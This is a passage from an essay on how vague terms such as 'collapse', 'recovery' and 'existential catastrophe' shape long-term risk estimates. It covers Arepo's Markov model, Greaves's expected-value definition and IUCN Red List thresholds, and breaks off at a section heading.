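A computer model needs a definite threshold for collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over a thousand years, and counts a civilisation as "on" while it has any resources left and "off" when it has none. The share of time that civilisation is "on" ranges from about 38 to 100 per cent across the ten futures.

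In one of these futures, a low-impact society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts for 240 years. It then lies dormant for a century, regains 60 units, runs for another 24 years and collapses again. This cycle repeats, and over the thousand years the society is on for about 384, or 38 per cent. If we instead count it as on only when it has more than a tenth of its original stock, or 60 units, then in the same simulated history it is on for only the first 216 years, or 22 per cent of the time.

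Blanco and colleagues chose their numbers to explore different possibilities, and say that many are not based on observation. But even with perfect data on resources, we would not know how much activity a civilisation needs to count as active.

### What would count as recovery?

"Recovery" is even vaguer than "collapse", because it depends on both how much a civilisation has lost and how much of that it must regain. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* finds that writers have used the word for regaining industry, for reaching today's level of technology, and for building a space programme that could settle other planets. A society with steam engines and telegraphs would have recovered only in the first sense.

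The same essay notes that Rodriguez moves between the first two senses. Her draft on recovery gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years. She puts the chance of recovering technological civilisation at 97 to 99.99 per cent, assuming that only natural threats to the species, such as asteroids, could prevent it. She has since marked the draft as outdated and now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time. Readers need to know whether she means the technology of 1830 or of today before they adjust her figures.

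MacAskill's estimate has the same problem. He thinks the chance of recovering from a collapse is 95 per cent or more with today's natural resources, and below 90 per cent if we have used up the accessible fossil fuels. According to the terminology essay, he never defines recovery, and his account of how it would happen stops at the first industrial revolution.

Survivors would also be unlikely to reinvent technologies in their original order. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, imagines old-fashioned windmills generating electricity for a local grid. A society might have antibiotics and radio but no cheap steel. To decide whether its technology was equivalent to ours, we would have to weigh what it had against what it lacked, as with Childe's traits.

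Dates for Rome's recovery can differ by more than a thousand years, depending on what counts as recovery. An emperor was crowned in the West again in 800, but the city's population did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s, according to A Happier World. No state has ruled the whole Mediterranean since the Roman Empire.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets the standard as whether survivors keep or can restore enough capacity for "a viable human future". They need not rebuild today's institutions or technologies. This standard is closer to what most people care about, but "viable" and "enough" are as vague as "recovery".

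*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025) defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the point at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. This definition is meant to mark when the danger returns, but it is as vague as the word "collapse". It also has the odd result that survivors with working nuclear missiles might count as recovered while still ploughing with oxen, because they might be able to destroy their own society.

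### Arepo's model of civilisation after a catastrophe

Arepo, who also wrote the essay on terminology, thinks that longtermists should worry less about recovery and more about whether civilisation ever spreads to other stars. An earlier series of posts by Arepo, *Courting Virgo*, sets out a model for estimating this. The first version has seven states:

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Extinction | The kind of life we value dies out before it can leave the solar system |
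| Survival | People struggle to stay alive in the years or decades after a catastrophe |
| Preindustrial | Technology is below the level of the first industrial revolution |
| Industrial | Technology has reached that level, but nobody can yet make weapons that could undo it |
| Time of perils | People can make such weapons, but have not yet built several self-sustaining settlements |
| Multiplanetary | At least two self-sustaining settlements are so far apart that some catastrophes could not reach both |
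| Interstellar | People live around at least two stars, and the model treats them as safe |

The model is a Markov chain. From each state, civilisation has a fixed probability of moving to each of the others, and those probabilities depend only on its present state and not on its history. To take a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a civilisation in the time of perils has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the stars directly, a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 40 per cent chance of falling back to the preindustrial state. From there, it has a 90 per cent chance of returning to the time of perils and otherwise dies out. Let s be the chance that a civilisation in the time of perils ever reaches the stars:

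s = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × s, so s = 0.5 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.78

The chance is higher than 50 per cent because a civilisation that falls back can try again. From the preindustrial state, the chance is 0.9 × 0.78, or about 70 per cent. A fall to that state therefore lowers the chance by about 8 percentage points, a tenth as much as extinction would.

Arepo is less optimistic about second attempts. A later version of the model drops the survival state and separates our time of perils from any future ones. In an early estimate, which Arepo warns against taking too seriously, the chance of reaching the stars is 52 per cent from our current state and 23 per cent from a preindustrial one. On these figures, falling back to a preindustrial state would be 56 per cent as bad as extinction. More elaborate versions let the chance fall with each catastrophe, as coal and phosphorus run out. They also divide the time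 of perils into years of progress, so that the model can include a recession.

Arepo admits that several of the states are hard to define. One suggested test for an industrial revolution is that energy capture per person (the total energy a person obtains from food, fuel and other sources) rises more than five times as much in one century as in any of the previous five. The historian Ian Morris estimates that in the West it rose by about 6,000 kilocalories a day in the eighteenth century and about 54,000 in the nineteenth. Of these two, only the nineteenth century passes the test, even though people usually date the start of the industrial revolution to the eighteenth.

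Arepo points out that a society might industrialise too slowly to pass at all. If energy capture rose by 500 kilocalories a day in one century, then by 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 in the next four, each rise would be only four times the one before. A society that began at about 30,000 would end at about 200,000, not far below Morris's estimate for the West in 2000, without an industrial revolution in any of the last four centuries.

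The start of the time of perils is also unclear, because nobody has said exactly how destructive a weapon must be to count, and future weapons may include some we have not imagined. Even extinction is unclear if another intelligent species evolves on Earth long afterwards. Arepo suggests assessing that species' prospects separately.

### How far a settlement moves the answer

Arepo uses a toy calculation to show why minor setbacks might matter. Suppose each year of the time of perils carries a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that throws civilisation back to an earlier state. If an economic depression delays progress by ten years, civilisation spends ten more years at risk.

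- The added chance of such a catastrophe is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2 per cent.
- If the catastrophe would reduce the expected value of the future by 20 per cent, the depression reduces it by 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.4 per cent.

Arepo considers this small compared with extinction, but thinks it may be worth attention if depressions are much more likely or much easier to prevent. The numbers are only illustrative.

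The time of perils ends when civilisation has enough self-sustaining settlements, but Arepo isn't sure which settlements count as self-sustaining. A well-stocked system of bunkers might qualify, or even New Zealand. A colony on another planet that could last only a few years without supplies might still repopulate the Earth after a nuclear winter. Arepo concludes that being self-sustaining may be more of a spectrum than a threshold.

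Suppose that we could have good bunkers in 50 years and a self-sufficient Martian city in 300. An analyst who assumes that the danger ends with the bunkers will calculate a 9.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe before then and an expected loss of 1.9 per cent. One who assumes that it ends only with the Martian city will calculate 45 per cent and 9 per cent. The two agree about the annual risk and both construction dates, yet their expected losses differ by about 7 percentage points, nearly eighteen times the loss from the depression.

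The two analysts can remove most of their disagreement by asking what the bunkers do. If bunkers would prevent half of these catastrophes from throwing civilisation back, the annual risk after year 50 falls to 0.1 per cent, not to zero. The chance of such a catastrophe within 300 years is then about 30 per cent, and the expected loss is about 6 per cent. Both analysts should accept this figure, whether or not they call a bunker a settlement. The boundary of "settlement" distorted the answer only because they assumed that the risk disappeared once it was crossed.

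This mistake is easiest to make when the date and the risk come from different sources. In 2025, Arepo gave the chance of getting through the time of perils as (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the annual risk and N the number of years left. With r at 1.6 per cent, the chance is 52 per cent if 40 years remain, 30 per cent if 75 remain and 1.1 per cent if 280 remain. Arepo's goal is an interstellar civilisation, but the two shorter periods come from predictions about a colony on Mars, which Arepo concedes is far from that goal. The dates are uncertain because nobody knows how fast the technology will develop, but comparing them also requires checking that they all refer to the same achievement.

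### Would it still be our civilisation?

Suppose our civilisation collapses, and 800 years later people build an industrial society of their own. We could say that our civilisation has recovered or that a second one has replaced it. Parfit discussed a similar puzzle about a club in *Reasons and Persons*. The club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Parfit thought we could know everything that had happened without being able to say whether it was the same club, and that we would not be missing any further fact.

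Civilisations are harder to trace than clubs, because they have no membership list or rule book. A society that arises after a collapse might descend from us but have forgotten us, or it might consist of people from a remote island who taught themselves to read our books. It might occupy our cities but follow none of our religions. Even the fall of Rome is disputed in this way. The eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453, and its people still called themselves Romans until the end, though modern historians usually call them Byzantines. Someone who counts them as Romans can say that Roman civilisation lost its western provinces in the fifth century and survived for another thousand years.

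The question also affects the versions of Arepo's model in which each collapse worsens prospects, because we have to count the collapses. If survivors of a nuclear war fire the remaining missiles twenty years later, we could count one catastrophe or two. Arepo would include the later launch in the original catastrophe. If each collapse cuts the chance of success by a fifth, the survivors keep 80 per cent of the original chance if we count one collapse and 64 per cent if we count two. As with the bunkers, we can avoid this dependence on the count by estimating what the second launch would destroy.

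Whether a later civilisation would do as well as ours is partly a factual question. Arepo thinks it would struggle, because each civilisation uses up the most accessible resources, so the next one progresses more slowly and faces a longer time of perils. With an annual risk of 0.1 per cent and a time of perils that would otherwise last 120 years, a second civilisation's chance of getting through is 84 per cent if progress takes 1.4 times as long, but 15 per cent if it takes 16 times as long. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that our wreckage could make rebuilding easier. Arepo replies that most of the metal would corrode or disperse within a few centuries, so it would be little help after a long dark age. Michael Dickens objected in the comments that scarce resources seem to make it harder to regain modern technology, but not to advance beyond it. Nobody knows how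 large the slowdown would be, though research could reduce this uncertainty.

If the later civilisation does just as well as ours would have done, however, a totalist will care about the deaths in the collapse and the time lost, but not about whether the civilisation is ours. Longtermists may not mind the delay much either. The terminology essay cites a calculation by Bostrom on which a delay of even ten million years would be a small loss compared with never reaching the stars.

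People who value particular things have more reason to care. Someone who agrees with Cohen that we should preserve valuable things that already exist will mourn our languages, religions and music, even if the new ones are as good. Frick would regret the broken connection with the past. But they can say what they regret without deciding whether the new society is the same civilisation. If people in it still perform Bach and read the Qur'an, they have less to regret than if nobody there has heard of either.

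"As well" also hides a disagreement about values. Haydn Belfield, a researcher who commented on the video by A Happier World, thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. By the standards of most recovery forecasts, a society that regained all our technology but brought back slavery would count as a success.

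## How definitions of existential catastrophe pass the vagueness on

Researchers use the term "existential catastrophe" partly to cover outcomes that most people would call disastrous even though humanity survives and recovers from collapse, such as a world that regains every modern technology but brings back slavery. Many define the term by how much value the future loses, so they don't have to start by settling who is human or what a civilisation is. But they then have to say how large the loss must be, whose probabilities to use, and what makes a future valuable.

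### From extinction to lost value

Greaves refines the definition of existential catastrophe as extinction, then concludes that any definition of that kind is too narrow. She describes three disasters that would leave people alive. A nuclear war or pandemic could reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced technology might never return. A totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently lower the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer.

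Defining existential catastrophe as extinction can also pick out the wrong event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Under this definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. But the regime did most of the damage when it took over, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

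Greaves therefore uses premature extinction as a benchmark and looks for a definition that covers any event at least about as bad. The benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. People who deny this may still dread a global tyranny, but they would need a different benchmark for it.

On the simplest definition of this type, which concerns actual value, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That future's value is whatever value would be lost if we all died out now, painlessly. It includes our effects on other animals but not the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

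The phrase "brings about" can make a small good deed count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help someone across the road, which slightly changes the timing of other people's lives and therefore which children they conceive. A century later, a descendant of one of those children founds a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds it a little strange, but possibly correct, to call your help an existential catastrophe, since nobody could have foreseen the tyranny and walking past might just as easily have led to one.

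We could avoid the result by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as drownings are part of a tsunami. But this rule would exclude the clearest cases, such as a permanent tyranny, where nearly all the harm comes in the centuries after the takeover. We could instead require the harm to be reasonably predictable, but predictability comes in degrees, and Greaves thinks anyone who adopts this requirement might as well define existential catastrophe by expected value.

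### How large is a large fraction?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed such a definition: "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Greaves turns it into an inequality. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

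E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

The left side is the expected value that the event removes. The right side is a fraction, α, of what immediate extinction would remove. Because both sides are differences, we don't have to decide which future has a value of zero.

Greaves admits that the value of α is "somewhat vague or arbitrary" and thinks this is desirable, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. To make "large" precise, she suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

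Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard a near-ideal future would be to reach, uses gambles to define what it means for a future to lose a percentage of its value. By this definition, a future has lost 70 per cent of its value if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the undamaged future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction soon. Some moral views do not allow these comparisons, and people who hold them cannot use α.

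Suppose that at most one of three disasters will happen this century:

| Disaster | Probability | Value lost | Catastrophe if α is 90%? | If α is 50%? | If α is 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent tyranny | 5% | 70% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent climate damage | 10% | 40% | No | No | Yes |
| **Probability of existential catastrophe** | | | **2%** | **7%** | **17%** |

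The expected loss is 0.02 × 100 + 0.05 × 70 + 0.10 × 40, or 9.5 per cent of the future's value, whatever α is. (The losses in the table are shares of a future without any of these disasters. Greaves compares each loss with today's expected value, which already allows for the risks. This changes 70 and 40 per cent to about 67 and 34, but none of the answers.)

Three analysts could therefore publish figures of 2, 7 and 17 per cent while agreeing on what might happen and how bad it would be.

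The choice of α makes no difference to a government that compares expected losses. Halving the risk of climate damage would save 2 per cent of the future's value and halving the risk of extinction would save 1 per cent, so the climate policy is better if the two cost the same. But if the government aims to reduce the probability of existential catastrophe and sets α at 90 per cent, the climate policy appears to achieve nothing.

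Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb of this second kind, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a case in which the rule does harm. There is a 1 per cent risk that terrorists will use new bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but its authoritarian control would permanently make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If V is the value of an undamaged future, the expected value is 0.99V without the world government and 0.95V with it. A loss of 5 per cent is too small to be an existential catastrophe on any reasonable α, so maxipok recommends the world government, which is the worse option.

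The choice of α would hardly matter if almost every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless, since few disasters would then destroy 40 or 70 per cent of the future's value. Bostrom has offered some support for this picture, suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best one. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects it, partly because different groups might divide up space. The value of the future would then vary with the share that went to groups with good values, which could be anything from none to all. An immortal dictator might also find out what was good and not care. These seem strong reasons to expect futures in the middle of the range, where the choice of α determines which events are existential catastrophes.

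The expected loss in the example stays at 9.5 per cent only if analysts agree about values. If one analyst thinks climate damage would destroy 40 per cent of the future's value and another thinks 10 per cent, their expected losses are 9.5 and 6.5 per cent, and no choice of α will make them equal.

### Three meanings of "potential"

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, not lost expected value. Convergence Analysis notes that Ord says he deliberately left undefined how the set of possible futures determines our potential. This makes "potential" ambiguous as well as vague, and Greaves distinguishes three things it could mean.

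Humanity's "potential" could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. To show why this fails, Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, though people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. The best future is still possible, so humanity has lost no potential in this sense. Yet the takeover is the sort of event that "existential catastrophe" should cover. If we take the definition literally, even extinction might leave our potential intact, because a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble everyone atom by atom.

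If we ignore such fanciful possibilities, we have to decide how probable a future must be to count as realistic. People under the dictatorship keep their potential if the cut-off is 0.5 per cent but lose it if the cut-off is 2 per cent.

"Potential" could also mean the expected value of the future, or what that expected value would be if humanity acted as well as it could. An invented example shows how much the three meanings differ. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, extinction is worth 0, and life under the dictatorship is worth no more than extinction.

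| Meaning of "potential" | Before the takeover | After it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible future | 100 | 100 | None |
| Expected future | 80 | 1 | 99% |
| Expected future if we act as well as we can | 95 | 90 | 5% |

The last row shows only a small loss because, if everyone acted well, the dictators would resign. Greaves rejects this reading for that reason, since we fear a permanent dictatorship precisely because we don't expect its rulers to act well. The reading does match a distinction in ordinary English between losing an ability and failing to use it. A free society that wastes every opportunity for a million years still has its potential in this sense, and some people may not want to put it in the same category as an unfree society. But a definition that excludes most dictatorships is of little use to people trying to prevent them. Greaves concludes that "potential" should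 mean expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say "expected value".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a similar dictatorship to criticise Bostrom's requirement that the destruction of potential be "permanent". If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out something we should try to avoid for the same reasons as existential catastrophes. If it is one and people later escape, the loss was not permanent. If we define existential catastrophe by actual value, we can say at the time only that the takeover is 99 per cent likely to be one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it by expected value instead, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens.

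If people later escape, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential "eucatastrophe", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. If the chance of escape disappears instead, that is a second existential catastrophe, because a "large fraction" of the remaining expected value has gone, even though little remained. With the numbers above, the first catastrophe removes 79 units and the second removes 1, so we learn hardly anything about how much was lost by counting existential catastrophes.

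### Whose probabilities?

To calculate expected value, we also have to choose a set of probabilities. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, the probabilities that a person's evidence supports. Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe then depends on whose evidence we use and when, because people have different evidence and acquire more of it over time.

If the evidence reasonably supports more than one set of probabilities, an event may have no definite status even after we fix α. Suppose an AI takeover would remove 85 per cent of expected value on one reasonable set of probabilities and 95 per cent on another. If α is 90 per cent, the takeover is an existential catastrophe on the second set but not on the first.

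In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has secretly used advanced technology to make itself permanent. The public don't know this, and reasonably think they have an 80 per cent chance of overthrowing it. Then they discover the truth. If freedom is worth 100 units and permanent dictatorship 0, the discovery lowers the expected value of the future from 80 to 0. The discovery therefore seems to be an existential catastrophe, although it only informed people of one that had already happened.

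Greaves solves this by changing how we work out E(C). When we ask how good the future would be if the discovery happened, we should hold fixed everything that the discovery would not affect. Learning about the regime's technology does not make the regime any stronger, so the expected value stays at 80 and the discovery is not a catastrophe. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging, as opposed to conditioning, which is the ordinary way of updating on news. Greaves prefers imaging but does not think the matter is very important, since preventing the discovery would not free anyone and so nobody would waste resources on it.

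We could instead use objective chances, like the chance that a fair coin lands heads. The chance of escape would then have been close to zero from the moment the regime made itself permanent, whatever people believed. But it is unclear which science we should take the chances from. Psychology and political theory might give different chances of a revolution, and if physics is deterministic, the chance at the level of particles is always 0 or 1. Greaves thinks this makes the approach needlessly complicated, though she accepts that others may reasonably prefer it.

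### A peaceful civilisation that never leaves Earth

People who agree on α and on every probability can still disagree about what is an existential catastrophe, because they value different things. For example, they might disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity became peaceful, prosperous and fair, decided never to settle space, and lived happily on Earth for another billion years.

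For a totalist, the decision to stay on Earth is almost as bad as extinction. At ten billion births a century, about 10¹⁷ more people would live. Newberry estimates that the Milky Way could hold 10³⁶ lives even without digital minds. If we had a one-in-a-million chance of settling it, deciding to stay would reduce the expected number of future lives from about 10³⁰ to 10¹⁷, a loss of all but one part in ten trillion. That would be an existential catastrophe on any reasonable choice of α.

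In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo calls this use of the term biased because it implies that an existential catastrophe would occur if everybody adopted a non-totalist population ethic, since they might then see no need to spread across the universe. Arepo strongly favours totalist views but objects to building them into the vocabulary.

Ord accepts a similar implication. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that if our potential greatly exceeds what we have now, anything that "simply locks in the current state" would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer immediately but may lose a great deal in the long run. The comparison is persuasive if stagnation means that people go on dying of diseases they could have cured. It is weaker for space settlement,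 because the child exists and misses out, but the people who would have lived in other galaxies never exist. People with person-affecting views may therefore think that nobody has lost anything.

Many people would see the peaceful civilisation as a success. Forethought describes a similar "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy and the Earth is an unspoilt paradise. A liberal who mainly wants people to live as they choose may think things can hardly get better. But Forethought points out that people who filled a galaxy with good lives might create billions of times as much value as people who never left the solar system. On some environmentalist views, and some that prioritise preventing suffering, widespread settlement of other stars would be the catastrophe. So whether or not humanity settles other stars, it may bring about an existential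 catastrophe by somebody's standards.

The totalist verdict has little support in common sense. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the intuition that we should not give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of a better future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction, however good that future would be. One explanation is that value has an upper limit, which a happy Earth would nearly reach. But then, strangely, what we should do today can depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, since they may already have brought total value close to the limit.

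These disagreements affect decisions in a way that the choice of α does not. Suppose the peaceful civilisation replaces climate damage in the earlier table, again with a probability of 10 per cent, and α is 50 per cent. The totalist, who thinks it loses practically everything, calculates a 17 per cent chance of existential catastrophe and an expected loss of 15.5 per cent. Someone who thinks it loses nothing calculates 7 per cent and 5.5 per cent. They would spend money differently as well as use the term differently. If it is indeterminate how good the peaceful civilisation would be, the expected loss is indeterminate too.

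### Should the definition leave values out?

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. Under Bostrom's definition, a nuclear war that killed everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would both be existential catastrophes. They doubt that most people would put these in the same category. As evidence that the values behind the definition are unusual, they cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism. They concede that unusual values may be correct, but worry that a small and influential group could choose which risks everyone else has to take.

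Cotton-Barratt and Ord tried to avoid taking sides by using "value" for whatever we care about. Cremer and Kemp reply that abstract wording can hide an author's values without removing them, and that Bostrom's open transhumanism is at least easy to notice and reject.

Cremer and Kemp also see a problem with the order of Ord's plan. He wants humanity to make itself safe from existential risks first, and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide what its potential is. But we cannot tell which risks threaten our potential without some idea of what it is. Ord could answer that almost everyone wants to avoid a nuclear winter or an asteroid strike, so we can start with those. Cremer and Kemp agree when the risk is extinction, but this answer doesn't help with more divisive choices. A transhumanist would see slowing down technology as a threat, while many other people would see it as a safety measure.

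They also criticise the vagueness that Greaves welcomes. They ask how severe the destruction must be, and how likely it must be to last, and conclude that the standard definitions are too ambiguous for rigorous risk assessment. The three analysts' reports of 2, 7 and 17 per cent support this conclusion. A vague term can still be good for naming a subject, as "poverty" is, even though nobody can count the poor without choosing a poverty line.

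Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four parts. Extinction ethics would ask whether human extinction would be good or bad, and existential ethics would ask which forms of society are good. The study of extinction risks and the study of catastrophic risks would investigate what might cause such events and how likely they are. A totalist and someone who cares only about the people alive now could then work together to estimate the probability that a pandemic will kill everyone. The division might also keep people from confusing existential catastrophe with extinction. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

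The proposal works best for extinction, though researchers would still have to decide which successors count as human. It works less well for tyranny, because a permanent dictatorship is not extinction and would have to fall under the study of catastrophes, where researchers cannot decide which governments are catastrophic without judging them. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that risk analysis will always involve some values, and want researchers to state theirs.

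Greaves considers whether to define existential catastrophe in purely descriptive terms, an idea that Ord and Cotton-Barratt have raised with her. Such a definition might suit scientists, who often avoid evaluative language. But she thinks scientists can study particular events, such as ways a regime could become permanent, without a value-free word for the whole category. Cremer and Kemp recommend something similar, but Greaves keeps the evaluative term as the reason for choosing those events.

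The other possible advantage of a descriptive definition is that people with different values can agree on which events are existential catastrophes and argue about how bad those events are. If the definition is evaluative, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but argue about which events qualify. Greaves doesn't think either kind of argument is clearly more useful. A descriptive definition seems better for published probabilities, since readers can at least tell what the number refers to.

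She sees a use for some descriptive conditions, and her preferred definition requires the loss of expected value to be permanent. This excludes a case in which a sadist creates and tortures more people this century than we expect to live after 2200, and life returns to normal once the sadist dies. The loss could be as large as the loss from extinction, but nobody who studies real risks worries about anything like it.

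The extra condition can also exclude events that people worry about. Greaves uses "humanity" in her definition to mean Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life. Vasco Grilo, in a 2024 commentary on Greaves, infers that an asteroid could kill every human without causing an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent species would probably evolve. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05 per cent.

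Grilo gets his average by doubling the 66 million years since the last mass extinction. This is weak evidence, because a species like ours has evolved only once in about four billion years of life on Earth. If the average wait were five billion years, the chance that no successor appears in time would be 82 per cent. Two people with the same values and the same α could therefore disagree about whether the asteroid would cause an existential catastrophe, because they disagree about how long a successor would take to evolve.

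## Reducing the vagueness with thresholds, clearer definitions and new terms

Ecologists needed tests for vague words long before anyone ran forecasting tournaments about global catastrophes. Governments wanted to know which species were endangered, but the boundary of "endangered" is no sharper than that of "humanity" or "collapse". By 2025 conservationists had applied their tests to more than 170,000 species, so we have a fairly good idea of how precise such tests are and the drawbacks of that precision.

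### Five kinds of unclear language

Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, whose taxonomy separates unclear language from ignorance of the facts, distinguish five kinds of unclear language and recommend a different treatment for each. Applied to long-term risk, their scheme looks like this:

| Kind | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Extinction" may or may not include replacement by successors | Say which meaning you intend |
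| Context dependence | A "large" economic loss in 2000 may be a modest one now | State the context, for example as a share of world output |
| Underspecificity | "A 5 per cent risk of extinction", with no date | Add the missing detail |
| Indeterminacy of theoretical terms | Present usage of "conscious" may leave open whether it applies to a silicon brain | Decide when the case arises |
| Vagueness | Generation 15,000 in the million-year case | Draw a sharp cut-off, allow degrees, or compare many cut-offs |

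A careful writer can deal with ambiguity, context dependence and underspecificity in a sentence or two. Vagueness takes more work.

The simplest way to deal with a vague term is to set a sharp cut-off. For example, defining a critically endangered species as one with fewer than 50 adults would include a species with 49 and exclude one with 51.

Fuzzy sets soften the boundary by letting a thing belong to a category to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose a species counts fully as critically endangered with 40 adults or fewer and not at all with 60 or more, and the degree falls evenly in between. A species with 49 adults is then critically endangered to degree 0.55 and one with 51 to degree 0.45, so losing one animal changes a species' status only slightly. But somebody still has to choose 40 and 60. The degrees also look like probabilities, but they don't express uncertainty about the number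 of animals, since the ecologist in this example has counted every one.

We can also avoid choosing a single cut-off by considering every reasonable one, an approach philosophers call supervaluation. If reasonable cut-offs run from 40 to 60, a species with 30 adults is critically endangered on all of them and one with 80 on none. A species with 49 adults is critically endangered on only some, so the method doesn't settle whether it is critically endangered. This reflects the vagueness of the term, but an agency with money for one breeding programme still has to decide which species gets it.

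### How the Red List makes "endangered" exact

IUCN (2012), the International Union for Conservation of Nature, uses sharp cut-offs for its Red List of threatened species. A species needs to meet only one of several tests for a category, and these are among the simplest:

| Test | Critically Endangered | Endangered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of adults able to reproduce | Fewer than 50 | Fewer than 250 |
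| Fall in that number over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, from causes that may not have ceased | At least 80% | At least 50% |
| Estimated chance of extinction in the wild | At least 50% within ten years or three generations | At least 20% within 20 years or five generations |

The category Extinct requires that there be zero survivors. The IUCN's standard is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Biologists may presume that a species has met this standard after exhaustive surveys of its historic range have found no individuals. The threshold is exact, so the vagueness is in the standard of evidence. A species that survives only in zoos or gardens goes into a separate category, Extinct in the Wild, which removes an ambiguity much as Torres's distinction between terminal and final extinction does.

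IUCN acknowledges that "no formal justification for these values exists", and it lists vague terms as a source of uncertainty alongside natural variation and measurement error. To make the sharp thresholds less disruptive, assessors move a species to a more threatened category at once, but to a less threatened one only when it has not met the criteria for the higher category for five years. A population that fluctuates between 49 and 51 adults therefore doesn't keep changing category.

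The tests give some surprising results for our own species. If births stopped everywhere, 4.5 billion people would still be alive in 2064, according to Swanson and Tayman's projection. But assessors do not count adults who will never produce young, so they would put the human population at zero and class us as Critically Endangered, though not yet Extinct. If a war killed 80 per cent of humanity and might not be over, the 1.6 billion survivors would also be Critically Endangered, the same category as a species with 49 adults. Yet Rodriguez thinks that humanity would probably survive with even a few million people. A steep decline is a bad sign in most species, so the test is reasonable for the Red List as a whole, but it could be badly wrong about an unusual species such as ours.

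These tests also do not help with the million-year case. IUCN's assessors start from the species that taxonomists recognise, so they can define "endangered" exactly without making "human" any less vague.

*Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that IUCN's thresholds have not changed since 2001, which lets people compare a species' status over decades. The guidelines have been updated 16 times, often to clarify words in the tests. For example, IUCN had to explain what makes a survey "exhaustive". It also had to standardise the maps that assessors use to measure how much land a species occupies. More of the land looks empty on a map with smaller squares, so an assessor could make a species seem more endangered by choosing a finer grid. The guidelines now specify squares two kilometres across.

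### Do exact definitions make people agree?

In a Red List study described by Akçakaya and colleagues, Keith and his co-workers gave assessors data on pairs of related species, from before one of each pair died out. The assessors correctly put the species that died out in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones. But their results varied a great deal, because they interpreted the same evidence differently when they estimated the numbers that the tests require. Exact thresholds therefore don't guarantee agreement. The study didn't compare clear wording with unclear wording, so we can't tell how much worse the disagreement would have been without the thresholds.

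The closest thing to a direct experiment on defining vague terms concerns words for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" to mean at least 90 per cent. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood such words. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, but came nearer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word. The participants were not risk assessors, and "likely" is simpler than "collapse" because it has only one dimension. The experiment still suggests that anyone who defines "extinction" should repeat the definition next to the forecast.

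### Extinction as a population below 5,000

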